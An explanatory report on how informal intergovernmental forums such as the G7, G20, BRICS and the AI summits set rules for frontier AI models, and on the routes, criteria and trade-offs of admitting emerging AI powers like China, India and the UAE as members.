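# Admitting emerging AI powers to the informal forums that set rules for frontier models

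## Which informal forums set rules for frontier AI?

An informal forum is a recurring meeting of governments that is not based on a treaty and cannot bind its members. Governments have used such forums to write most of their joint rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Examples are the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies, the wider Group of Twenty (G20), and a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The forums with the most detailed rules have few members. Several states outside them, including China, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, have enough engineers, computing power, customers or money to affect how companies build frontier models and who can use them.

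Enlargement means admitting emerging AI powers as full members. Governments can also involve outsiders in more limited ways. A host can invite a state to a single meeting as a guest, with no right to return or to block a text. A state can also become an endorser, which means it supports a published text but takes no part in the later decisions of the group that wrote it.

### Between a one-off meeting and a treaty organisation

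*Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011), an early version of the authors' 2013 article, gives the definition of these organizations that most later work builds on. Their members are states, which share an expectation about purpose instead of a binding agreement and meet regularly without an independent secretariat. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) tightens the definition for a later dataset. It requires at least three states, expectations that the members state openly (in a communiqué, for instance), and representatives senior enough to make political commitments for their governments.

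The 2011 paper places informal organisations on a spectrum of formality. The spectrum starts with no organisation at all, then moves to unspoken norms and single agreements such as the Plaza communiqué on exchange rates. A conference series comes next, with a host that invites guests for the duration and borrows staff from elsewhere. An informal organisation is a step further along because it has members who expect to meet again. Bodies with a treaty, a headquarters and permanent staff, such as NATO and the World Trade Organization, are towards the formal end, and the European Union is beyond them because it can make rules and enforce them centrally. Vabulas and Snidal concede that the ordering is rough, since a body can be formal in one respect and loose in another. Members of an informal group can even sign a treaty, as those of BRICS, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South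 Africa, did when they founded the New Development Bank. BRICS itself still has no charter.

On the strict test, only three of the main AI bodies qualify: the G7, the G20 and BRICS. The AI summits look more like a conference series, since they have no members. The international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models, does not qualify because the 2020 definition excludes networks of technical officials who cannot make broad political commitments. The looser definition at the start of this section includes all five. The difference matters for proposals to admit a country to the summits, because there is no membership for it to join.

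Informal organisations are common and usually last. Abbott and Biersteker, in *Informality in Global Governance*, count 28 in 1990 and 82 in 2014, while the number of treaty organisations grew by only about 7 per cent. Of the 149 informal organisations that Vabulas and Snidal traced back to 1815, only 19 had ended without a successor by 2017, though many are young and have had little time to fail. Another 36 had acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both. Informal organisations tend to be small, averaging 24 members against 37 for treaty organisations. The 2020 paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of coordinating many members without staff, which is a reason to expect enlargement to cause problems in any field.

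### What governments gain and what they give up

Governments that prefer informal forums do so mostly because these forums cannot bind them. Vabulas and Snidal list four advantages: states keep more of their autonomy, can change course without amending a treaty, control who learns what, and negotiate with less effort. Agreement can come fast because diplomats do not have to foresee every contingency and no parliament has to ratify the result. In August 2011, as financial markets fell, G20 governments held an unannounced conference call and published no agenda or minutes.

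Secrecy matters more when security is at stake. In the 2020 dataset, 32 per cent of informal organisations deal mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of treaty organisations. Nuclear export controls show why, because governments may want to publicise the standard while keeping the information needed to apply it away from rogue actors. Frontier AI probably presents a similar problem, since a full account of how a model helped with a simulated cyberattack would also help an attacker.

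A drawback of informality is that no independent body checks whether members keep their commitments. A member that ignores one risks little beyond its reputation, and a dissatisfied member can leave. Skipping ratification also means skipping the public debate that might have built support for the agreement or held ministers to account.

When a forum has no secretariat, the yearly host organises its meetings and gains considerable influence over the agenda and guest list. The American presidency of the G20 in 2026 is an extreme case. The United States did not invite South Africa, a full member, to the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The National's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026). It also left out the heads of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, who normally attend.

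States outside an informal forum face a different problem. When the leading economies agreed on a common position before an IMF meeting, they could regard their group as a useful supplement to the IMF, but to IMF members who had not been present, it looked like a replacement that had already made the decision. Still, Vabulas and Snidal reject the idea that informality serves only powerful states, citing the early BRIC meetings. Abbott and Biersteker find China, Russia, India and Brazil among the most frequent participants in informal organisations. These governments are familiar with such organisations but lack seats in some of the forums that matter most for AI.

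### Frontier models and emerging AI powers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 used much the same definition, but also included some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. Because the threshold is relative, a promise about "frontier models" made in 2023 covers different systems in 2026, even if its wording hasn't changed. This makes it harder to check whether a state kept the promise.

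"Emerging AI power" has no agreed definition, but a workable one is a state outside the G7 with enough AI capability, computing power, talent, market size or capital to affect how companies build frontier models or how people use them. These criteria favour different countries. India has the talent and the market. The Gulf monarchies have capital and are using it to buy computing power. China meets nearly every criterion, although "emerging" describes it poorly because its companies already compete near the frontier. South Korea and Singapore also qualify, although they are usually left out of debates about the "Global South".

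### What counts as a rule when nothing binds

These bodies set rules by producing texts and practices that governments and companies may follow. Principles are the most general kind. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty body of mostly rich states, adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and the G20 took up a version of them within weeks. Codes of conduct are more detailed. The G7's Hiroshima code of 2023 lists eleven actions for companies that develop advanced AI, such as testing a system before and after release and sharing information about incidents. This sharing is the basis for incident alerts, which are warnings that one developer or government passes to others after a dangerous failure.

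The safety institutes develop shared testing methods. Their network met in San Diego in December 2025 to compare ways of running automated tests on AI models. The American standards agency, NIST (2026), described the outcome as a preliminary consensus. NIST added that the American institute would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests", so national interests remain part of this technical work.

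Terms of access to models are the newest kind of rule, and perhaps the one that emerging powers will care about most. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to deny non-Americans access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the company had to suspend access for all customers. Days later G7 leaders met at Evian in France and discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. The scheme was still under discussion, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Because the restriction was an American order, the other six governments could only ask the United States for an exception.

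Everything else these forums produce also depends on national action. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) surveys AI diplomacy up to mid-2025 and concludes that states still control the agenda, the text and its implementation, however many companies take part. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined the leaders for lunch at Evian, but the leaders issued the statement, which gave finance ministers and central bank governors a task on frontier models (G7, 2026). A summit text often starts to have effects through such tasks, when officials turn some of it into supervision, procurement rules or law at home, and it has no further effect if they do not.

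### The main bodies and who sits in them

The table lists the five informal bodies, followed by two treaty-based bodies for contrast. "Consensus" means members adopt a text only if none of them objects.

| Body | AI work began | Members | Secretariat | How it decides | Main output on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 2018 among leaders; 2023 on advanced models | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US; the EU takes part | None; yearly host | Consensus | Code of conduct, leaders' statements |
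| G20 | 2019 | The G7 states, Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey; the EU and the African Union | None; yearly host | Consensus | General principles |
| BRICS | 2023 | Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, South Africa, UAE; Saudi Arabia's status is unclear | None; yearly chair | Consensus | Leaders' statement on AI governance (2025) |
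| AI summits | 2023 | No members; the host invites | None; each host organises | Each state endorses the text or stays out | Declarations, company pledges |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | None; the UK coordinates | Agreement among institutes | Shared testing methods |
| OECD (treaty body) | 2019 for its principles | 38 states | Permanent, in Paris | Consensus | AI Principles |
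| UN dialogue and scientific panel (under the UN Charter) | 2025 | All UN members in the dialogue; 40 experts on the panel | UN staff | Discussion in the dialogue; the experts agree their own reports | Summaries of debate, scientific reports |

In practice, consensus does not always require every member to support the whole statement. At the G20 finance meeting in Asheville in 2026, China withheld support from four paragraphs and the rest of the statement stood, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026), which cites the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa. When agreement fails altogether, the host can publish a chair's statement in its own name. The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an automated news report, describes the United States doing so after foreign ministers met in Atlanta in October.

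The safety institutes' network has been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The membership in the table comes from the UK's institute, AISI (2026).

China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong to both the G20 and BRICS. Saudi Arabia is in the G20, but its place in BRICS is ambiguous. The UAE belongs to BRICS but not the G20. Mereja reports that it will attend the G20 summit in Miami as one of thirteen guest countries, alongside Qatar and Vietnam. South Korea is in the G20 and the safety institutes' network. Singapore and Kenya are in the network but not in the G20 or BRICS. The AI summits have been more open from the start. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi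 Arabia and the UAE all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and India hosted the February 2026 summit.

The OECD also includes some non-members in its work through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which follows the OECD principles. Ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired the GPAI council in New Delhi that month, according to GPAI (2026). China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, and since 2025 it has promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

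Participation is uneven across the outputs in the table. China, India, Brazil and the Gulf states take part where governments write general principles and declarations. But none of them belongs to the G7, which wrote the code of conduct and is discussing access to models, or to the network where officials work out how to test models. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, found a similar gap in a sample of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none.

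## How does an informal forum admit a new member?

The G7 has no charter, so it has no written procedure for admitting India, Brazil or any other country. The G20 has no such procedure either. BRICS leaders agreed on criteria for expansion in 2023 but still decide case by case.

In practice, a government can join an informal forum in four ways. The members can admit it by consensus, the host can invite it, it can endorse a text that others wrote, or it can help found a new group.

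| Route | Who proposes | Who can block | What the entrant promises | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of members | Any member, often the host | Any member | General support for the forum's aims | A lasting seat and the power to block texts |
| Host's invitation | The host | The host | Almost nothing | A voice at one year's meetings |
| Endorsement of a text | The governments that wrote it | Usually nobody, if the text is open to all | Support for the text as it stands | Public association with the text |
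| New group | One or a few founding governments | Nobody outside, though invited states can decline | Support for the founding aims | A seat from the start |

### Consensus of the existing members

Russia's entry into the G7, which turned it into the G8, took most of the 1990s. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, met the seven leaders at the time of their 1991 London summit. Russia joined their political discussions in 1994 and became a full member at the Birmingham summit in 1998. Any of the seven could have blocked its entry, and they asked Russia for no formal promise. The Clinton administration hoped that a seat would help President Boris Yeltsin continue his reforms and make it easier for him to accept NATO's expansion to the east. Russia gained less than the new name suggested, since the finance ministers kept meeting without it.

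The G8 also had no procedure for removing a member. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the other seven leaders met in The Hague and announced that they were suspending their own participation in the G8. They then held that June's summit in Brussels without Russia, instead of in Sochi. They were able to exclude Russia this way because all seven agreed. In their statement, they said that Russia had acted against the group's shared beliefs, so they were applying a values test sixteen years after admitting Russia.

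The African Union's admission to the G20 was much quicker. The union had asked for a seat, and India took up the request during its G20 presidency in 2023. Prime Minister Narendra Modi wrote to the other leaders in June and announced their agreement at the New Delhi summit in September. The European Union's existing seat helped because it gave the G20 a precedent for including a regional body.

Even a full member can't make the host put a subject on the agenda, so the African Union's seat has brought it influence mainly when the host shared its priorities. Under South Africa's presidency in 2025, finance ministers endorsed a framework on African debt, the cost of capital and reform of the development banks. Mereja reports that the American presidency then dropped most of that agenda.

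Consensus also lets one government keep an applicant out, as China has done with India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports.

An applicant can also turn down an invitation, as Argentina did during the BRICS expansion of 2023. In August that year, leaders meeting in Johannesburg invited Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Argentina's government had wanted to join, but a new president, Javier Milei, was elected in November and declined in December, days before membership would have begun. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the UAE joined in January 2024, and Indonesia followed a year later.

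Saudi Arabia has neither accepted nor refused membership in BRICS. Russian diplomats have given different accounts of its status, according to Vedomosti's *В МИДе разъяснили статус Саудовской Аравии в БРИКС* (2026). In February 2025 one said that Saudi Arabia had attended some BRICS events and that Moscow had regarded it as a full member since January 2024. In June 2026 a deputy foreign minister said that it had taken no part in BRICS events since 2024. The Saudi foreign minister attended the New Delhi summit in September 2026 as the representative of an invited country, although the BRICS website lists Saudi Arabia as a member. *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), an Indian news site's copy of the summit text, describes BRICS as a group of eleven but names only ten countries, omitting Saudi Arabia.

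This ambiguity suits the Saudi government. The Indian Express's *Why Saudi Arabia engages with BRICS without formally joining it* (2026) points out that China and India are among the largest buyers of Saudi oil, while the kingdom depends on American weapons and is negotiating technology and nuclear agreements with Washington. In an informal forum, each side can describe the relationship as it likes. Joining a treaty organisation normally requires a signed document, so a state could not stay undecided for three years and still be listed as a member.

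The power to block agreement separates full members of BRICS from everyone else. Their foreign ministers could not agree on a joint declaration in New Delhi in May 2026, so India issued a chair's statement instead. India's World's *The Delhi Meeting* (2026) notes that even this text had footnoted reservations to two of its 63 paragraphs. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, blamed a narrow dispute between two countries, connected with the conflict between Israel and Iran, according to allAfrica's *Expanded Brics Presents Opportunity to Strengthen Consensus* (2026). The leaders did adopt a declaration in September.

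BRICS also has ten "partner countries", among them Malaysia, Nigeria and Vietnam. The September declaration encourages them to take part in meetings and joint projects, but the paragraph about them does not give them a say in decisions. Partners therefore rank between one-time guests and members.

### Invitation by the host

Bloomberg (2025) reports that diplomats from smaller and emerging economies prize invitations to the G20. Guests don't have to promise anything in return. Successive hosts have invited Spain so regularly that it calls itself a permanent guest. *Friedrich Merz calls on Trump to invite South Africa to G20 summit* (News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Chancellor Merz of Germany thanked President Trump for inviting Spain, the Netherlands and Poland to Miami and said he would work to keep them involved. The United Kingdom, as the next host, will decide whether to invite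 them again.

The American government used its position as host of the 2026 G20 summit in Miami to keep out a member, South Africa, by refusing to invite it. Trump announced the decision on 26 November 2025. TRT World's *Trump bars South Africa from 2026 G20 summit in Miami* (2025) reports that he cited abuses against white farmers, part of a series of accusations that the outlet calls unfounded. He also complained that South Africa had refused to hand over the presidency in the customary way at the Johannesburg summit, which his government had boycotted. South Africa says its officials gave the presidency's documents to an American embassy official at the foreign ministry because no American delegation had come to the summit.

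A week later, in *America Welcomes a New G20*, Secretary of State Rubio (2025) extended the ban to the whole American presidency. The ban took effect by 15 and 16 December, when the United States held the first meeting of sherpas, the officials who prepare the summit for their leaders. The American account, reproduced in NE Global's *Washington takes the reins of the G20 for 2026* (2025), lists every other G20 member as present.

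South Africa's objection is that a host has no authority over membership. The South African Presidency's *President Ramaphosa notes US statement on South Africa’s G20 participation* (2025) describes the country as a member in its own right, whose seat depends on the agreement of all the others. Several governments have taken the same position:

- Russia and Brazil called in February 2026 for the full restoration of South Africa's rights as a member, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия и Бразилия призвали к полному восстановлению членских прав ЮАР в G20* (2026).
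- BRICS leaders wrote in their September declaration that any change in G20 membership needs "consensus of all members", as quoted in TASS's *BRICS nations see any arbitrary revision of G20 membership as inadmissible*.
- Russia's G20 sherpa, Denis Agafonov, called the decision unlawful in October and said that the forum belongs equally to all its participants, according to Sputnik's *G20 Could Become Platform for Discussing AI Regulation*.

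Russia has an interest in this principle after its suspension from the G8, but the objection also comes from outside BRICS. France has backed South Africa's participation as a full member, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*, and Merz asked Trump to invite it. The chairperson of the African Union Commission condemned the exclusion and said he would work with the British presidency to prevent another.

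The objectors seem to be right about membership. The G20 works by consensus, and even Rubio limited the ban to the American presidency and wrote that South Africa could have a seat again after changing its policies. But their protests made no difference in 2026, because nobody could overrule the host by issuing an invitation or hear an appeal. Other members could have stayed away, but South Africa never asked them to. President Cyril Ramaphosa said each country must decide for itself, and his spokesman said South Africa would "take a commercial break" until the British presidency, according to Modern Ghana's *South Africa prepared to 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025). UA.News' *South Africa moves on from U.S. G20 invitation snub* (2026) reports that South African officials were in contact with London about the next summit by October 2026.

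Poland's position is harder to classify. Rubio wrote that it would "assume its rightful place in the G20", but TimesLIVE (2025) found it unclear whether he meant membership. The American account of the December meeting calls Poland a "full guest participant". The summit website lists it among the 19 participating states and the other 13 guests separately. No consensus decision has made Poland a member, so the next host could leave it out without expelling a member.

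### Endorsement of a text

Endorsement is the easiest route because existing members give up nothing. The AI summits rely on it, and so does the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, through which countries outside the G7 support the G7's work on AI. Non-members of the OECD can also adhere to its AI Principles.

An endorser makes the same commitments, at least on paper, as the governments that wrote the text. It can then show companies and other governments that it accepts a recognised standard, and it may be invited to meetings about putting the text into practice. This may be worthwhile for a small state with no AI industry, but India or the UAE would be accepting rules for their own companies without a vote on later changes.

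### Founding a new group

Governments that cannot agree to enlarge a forum, or don't want to, can start another with more members. The G20 began this way, after the G7 finance ministers learned from the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 that they could not stabilise markets without the large emerging economies. Paul Martin of Canada and Lawrence Summers of the United States took the lead, and by Canadian accounts they sketched a first list of countries on an envelope. The G7 ministers announced the new group in September 1999, and it met in Berlin that December.

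The ministers looked for economies that mattered to the world financial system and for a spread of regions, but they published no formula. They did not choose by size alone, since South Africa got a seat while Spain and the Netherlands, which had larger economies, did not. The emerging economies had no part in drawing up the list. They made no binding promise when they accepted, and their seats gave them the same power to block as the G7 states.

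When leaders met over the 2008 financial crisis, they used the finance ministers' list, which did not change until the African Union joined in 2023. Removing a country would have required that country's consent, and adding one would have encouraged others to apply. The founding of a forum is therefore a rare chance to join without persuading every member.

Saha and Sharma trace BRICS to 2006, when Russia hosted a G8 summit in St Petersburg and invited some non-members. While they were there, the Russian, Indian and Chinese leaders held a separate meeting of their own. The foreign ministers of the three countries and Brazil met in New York later that year, and the four countries held their first summit in 2009. South Africa joined in 2011.

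China is now trying the same route in AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, describe it as an attempt by dissatisfied states to contest existing rules by building a new institution. Any sovereign state could join under the proposed design. When the paper appeared in June 2026, the plans did not specify who would fund the organisation or how it would make decisions. Members of existing forums cannot veto a new one, but its founder has to give other states a reason to join.

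### Values tests and capability tests

Every route requires someone to decide which states are suitable. They can apply a values test, based on whether a state shares a political commitment such as democracy or human rights, or a capability test, based on what the state or its companies can do. Rubio used both against South Africa. He argued that its economy no longer ranked among the world's twenty largest, and wrote that it could return when ready to rejoin "the family of prosperous and free nations".

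Guey and colleagues tried to find out which tests AI governance bodies apply. They chose fifteen prominent instruments and institutions to represent four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, universal bodies, regional strategies from the Global South, and Chinese-led initiatives. Using public documents, they classified the way each one admits members. They also rated how strongly each emphasised various principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the ratings into one score:

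orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The score ranges from −2 to +3. The EU AI Act scores −2, which means it received full marks for rights and safety and zero for the other three. The table groups the fifteen cases by entry condition.

| Entry condition | Cases | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | G7 Hiroshima Process, Council of Europe AI convention, Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), network of AI safety institutes | −1.5 to −1.0 |
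| Capability | OECD AI Principles | −1.0 |
| Club | Bletchley summit, Seoul summit, BRICS statement on AI | −1.0 to +2.0 |
| Region | EU AI Act, ASEAN guide, African Union AI strategy | −2.0 to +1.5 |
| Open to any state | UN dialogue and panel, UNESCO recommendation, China's 2023 initiative, WAICO (proposed) | 0.0 to +2.0 |

All four bodies with a values test emphasise rights and safety more than sovereignty and development, while none of the four open to any state does. A state that joins a body with a values test declares its political character as well as its views on AI. GPAI is typical of these bodies because its founders defined it in 2020 by human rights and shared democratic values.

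Part of this pattern follows from the method, because a founding document that mentions human rights can both place a body in the "shared values" row and lower its orientation score. The classification is also debatable. The OECD principles are the only case with a capability test, yet the paper elsewhere groups them with the bodies that tie AI to democracy and human rights. "Club" appears in the results but not among the four entry conditions listed in the method section. Some cases, such as the EU AI Act, are laws or texts that nobody joins.

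The sample is also small and hand-picked, while an earlier inventory found more than a hundred institutions in the field. The paper is a draft, and its authors have not tested whether other coders would reach the same scores. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the paper rates WAICO by what the Chinese government says it will be. The study is useful for learning what these bodies say about themselves, but it gives no evidence about how they treat applicants.

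A strict democracy test would exclude China and the Gulf monarchies however advanced their models or data centres were, while India and Brazil would have a strong case for entry. Under a capability test, China would have the strongest case of the emerging AI powers. Either test would be hard to apply in a forum without written rules, because each member could interpret it differently.

### Do allies get in more easily?

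Stated criteria may not decide who is admitted. Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard University, argues in *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) that governments choose fellow members of international organisations much as people choose members of a social club. They favour states whose foreign policy is close to their own, even when the organisation deals with trade or finance. In an earlier article, *The Forces of Attraction* (2021), Davis and Tyler Pratt studied membership in more than 200 economic organisations. They estimated that geopolitical alignment, such as a military alliance with existing members, explained nearly half of membership decisions better than economic factors did.

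That is a large share for organisations whose official business is economic. It doesn't show that an alliance alone gets a state in, because allies also tend to trade more and have similar institutions, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effects of these factors. Most of the evidence also comes from treaty organisations. The pattern might be stronger in informal forums, because unwritten criteria leave members more discretion.

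The cases above fit Davis's argument fairly well. The G7 admitted Russia when its members hoped it would be a partner and suspended the arrangement when they saw Russia as an adversary. Rubio praised Poland's partnership with the United States and held South Africa's relations with Iran against it. Saudi Arabia's hesitation to join BRICS suggests that alignment affects applicants' decisions too, since joining could damage its relations with Washington.

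The founding of the G20 fits less well. The G7 ministers invited China and Russia to join, though neither was an ally, because a financial crisis in any large economy could spread to their own.

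## Why might more members help or weaken a forum?

Like financial crises, frontier models can do damage across borders, which is a reason to give a seat to every state that hosts a company training them. Admitting more of these states lets a forum address more of the problem. But if the forum decides by consensus, each new member also gets a veto, which makes agreement harder.

Political scientists discuss this in terms of breadth and depth. Breadth is how many states and how much of the regulated activity an agreement covers. Depth is how much it requires members to change what they would otherwise do. If every AI company already publishes a safety policy, a promise to make companies publish one has no depth, however many governments sign it.

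### What new members bring

How much coverage a forum gains depends on which states join. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, distinguish the number of states that affect a problem from the membership of the institution, which governments choose. Sulphur from factories in the American Midwest falls as acid rain on two countries, so those two can deal with it, while greenhouse gases from the same factories affect everyone. Only a few states host a developer near the AI frontier, so admitting one of them can add more coverage than admitting fifty states without one, although those states still matter as customers and as hosts of data centres.

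New members also bring information. Each government learns mostly about failures on its own territory, and a model may misbehave in Hindi or Portuguese in ways that testers in London would miss, so pooling reports helps everyone. Koremenos and her co-authors add that governments often have private reasons not to share fully or honestly, so a seat allows them to share information but doesn't ensure that they will.

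Adding members may also make a forum's rules more legitimate, though this is harder to measure. A government can defend a rule more easily at home if it helped write it, and a government that had no say may see the rule as someone else's. But the gain may vary by audience. Voters in a democracy might trust a safety code less if they learned that governments they distrust had shaped it.

Finally, enlargement may reduce the number of rival bodies. Excluded states can evade or undermine an institution's rules, or build alternatives. Powerful states also take issues elsewhere when a forum doesn't suit them. The World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious place to negotiate patent rules, but Koremenos and colleagues point out that the countries with the most patents took the issue to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had better means of enforcement. States that have a seat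 may still build alternatives. China, India, Brazil and Russia were all in the G20 when they held the first BRIC summit in 2009.

### What they cost

Whoever drafts a forum's text has to find out what each government will accept and which concessions to one will annoy another. This gets harder as the forum grows, even though diplomats don't negotiate every pair separately. Seven governments form 21 pairs, 20 form 190 and 60 form 1,770.

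Treaty organisations can cope with more members by giving work to a central staff. They can also remove vetoes, as the European Union did when it moved towards qualified majority voting as it grew. Koremenos and her colleagues expect both changes as membership rises. An informal forum that keeps its consensus rule and has no secretariat can do neither, so each extra member probably strains it more than the same member would strain a treaty organisation.

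Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, reports that other scholars expect informal bodies to work well when they have few members with similar interests, a narrow agenda, and urgent or sensitive problems to deal with. Adding members usually makes the interests more varied and the agenda broader. Roger doubts that governments match institutions to problems so neatly, since bodies that deal with money laundering, for example, are more formal in some regions than in others. He argues that officials in powerful states often choose informality to protect their freedom of action, and that politicians use it to get around opponents at home. If he is right, a forum could stay informal long after it has grown too large for informality to work.

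**Illustration: the chance of consensus.** Suppose that each member accepts a draft with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* members accept is 0.95ⁿ:

- with 7 members, about 70 per cent
- with 20 members, about 36 per cent
- with 60 members, about 5 per cent

To keep the chance that every member accepts at 70 per cent, each member would have to be about 98.2 per cent likely to accept in a forum of 20, and about 99.4 per cent likely in a forum of 60.

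Real governments do not decide independently. Allies tend to object to the same drafts, and if all members always did so, the chance of consensus would stay at 95 per cent however many members there were. Rivals tend to object to different drafts, since wording that satisfies the United States may be what China opposes, and so more drafts fail. At worst, no two members ever object to the same draft. The chance of consensus would then be 65 per cent with seven members, because their 5 per cent chances of objecting add up to 35, and zero with 20. Adding a twenty-first member who agrees with the others on nearly everything therefore lowers the chance of consensus very little, while adding a member with opposed interests can lower it much more, even in a small group.

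The calculation also leaves out changes to the draft. Officials consult other members beforehand and remove whatever would provoke a veto, and a government that is alone in objecting may give way. A large forum can therefore publish an agreed text every year while the text gets weaker. Members can sometimes avoid choosing between a weaker text and no text by letting one of them withhold support from particular paragraphs, as China did at Asheville.

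Leaks differ from the other drawbacks of adding members because they are irreversible. Every additional delegation gives more people copies of the documents, and one careless or hostile recipient is enough to leak them. Even before anything leaks, a government that expects a leak will hold back its most useful material. A forum could therefore gain one member's test results but receive less candid information from several others. One remedy is to keep a smaller group for sensitive business, as the G7 finance ministers did after Russia joined the G8.

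### Coverage, depth and the developer left outside

One simple way to compare a narrow agreement with a wide one is to multiply the share of activity each covers by its depth. For example, on an arbitrary depth scale from 0 to 10, a small forum that covers 70 per cent of frontier development at depth 8 scores 0.70 × 8 = 5.6. A larger forum that covers 95 per cent scores higher as long as its depth stays above 5.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.9, which is roughly a quarter less than the small forum's depth.

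This method works reasonably well for pollution, where each tonne does roughly the same harm. It can be badly wrong where one developer is enough to cause the harm. Suppose ten developers each have a one-in-two chance of releasing a model that makes some catastrophe possible. The odds are deliberately high. Without rules, the chance of at least one release is 99.9 per cent. Rules that work perfectly on five developers reduce it only to 96.9 per cent, and perfect rules for nine still leave it at 50 per cent. Measured by the product, the rules for nine achieve nine-tenths of the possible benefit, though they remove only half of the risk.

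The product is much more accurate when the odds are low. If each of ten developers has a 1 per cent chance of such a release, perfect rules for nine of them cut the total risk from 9.6 per cent to 1 per cent, close to the nine-tenths reduction that the product gives. The answer therefore depends on how dangerous each developer is and on whether the one outside resembles the rest. It may not, because the developers who would have to change most have the most reason to stay out. Customers whom regulated companies turn away can also go to the outsider. If the outsider releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, people inside the member states can run it too.

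A wide agreement reduces the risk only if it is strict enough to stop a dangerous release and covers everyone capable of making one. If all ten developers accept a text because it lets them carry on as before, the risk stays at 99.9 per cent. Neither the number of member states nor average depth measures whether an agreement meets both conditions.

### Starting small and admitting members later

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) makes the best-known case for admitting members in sequence. It argues that institutions that start small and grow tend to end up with deeper cooperation than those that start with many members.

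Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning with an example of eleven states. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution, state 11 wants the loosest, and all members must adopt the same limit. If all eleven join and decide by majority vote, they adopt the limit preferred by state 6, which is in the middle. If only states 1 to 5 join, state 3 is in the middle and the limit is much stricter. The founders can then admit other states as they become willing to accept a strict limit. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom use a two-thirds majority, but Gilligan finds that this doesn't change the main point.

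The European Community began in roughly this way, with six states, partly because some other European governments did not want to integrate as far. But a small group gets no cooperation from the states outside it while they wait. With frontier models, such a group could leave out the developer most likely to cause harm.

Informal forums decide by consensus, so how strict their rules can be depends on the least willing member rather than the one in the middle. This makes starting with a wide membership look even worse. But consensus also protects what the founders have already written, because a newcomer can stop them from strengthening a text but can't weaken it without their agreement.

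That protection is less useful when the rules need revising. A code that governments wrote for the models of 2023 has to be updated as models improve, and later entrants can veto each revision. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines a similar problem in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which also worked by consensus. The paper examines whether an institution's ability to promote cooperation may decline as it adds members, even if breadth and depth do not conflict when states found it.

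### Different obligations for different members

Gilligan replies that the conflict between breadth and depth comes from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. He gives the example of three states that share a polluted body of water, only two of which care about cleaning it up. The third wants a high limit for itself but doesn't want the other two to pollute more. The two can therefore set strict limits for themselves and give the third a loose one that is still below its present level. All three are better off, and including the reluctant state has not made the other two do less.

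In his formal model, each state *i* chooses a level of pollution *xᵢ* and has a preferred level *zᵢ*. Its welfare is

*Uᵢ* = −(*xᵢ* − *zᵢ*)² − Σ *xⱼ*²

where the sum runs over all the other states. A state loses when it has to move away from its preferred level, and it loses whenever anyone else pollutes. One state proposes a list of members with a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty for that round, and the right to propose may pass to someone else. Once a treaty exists, the members punish a cheater by going back to their old pollution levels for a while.

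Gilligan works through a case with five states. The first four each prefer to pollute 1 unit and the fifth prefers 2. State 1 makes the proposal.

| Arrangement | State 1 | States 2, 3 and 4, each | State 5 | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Treaty without state 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

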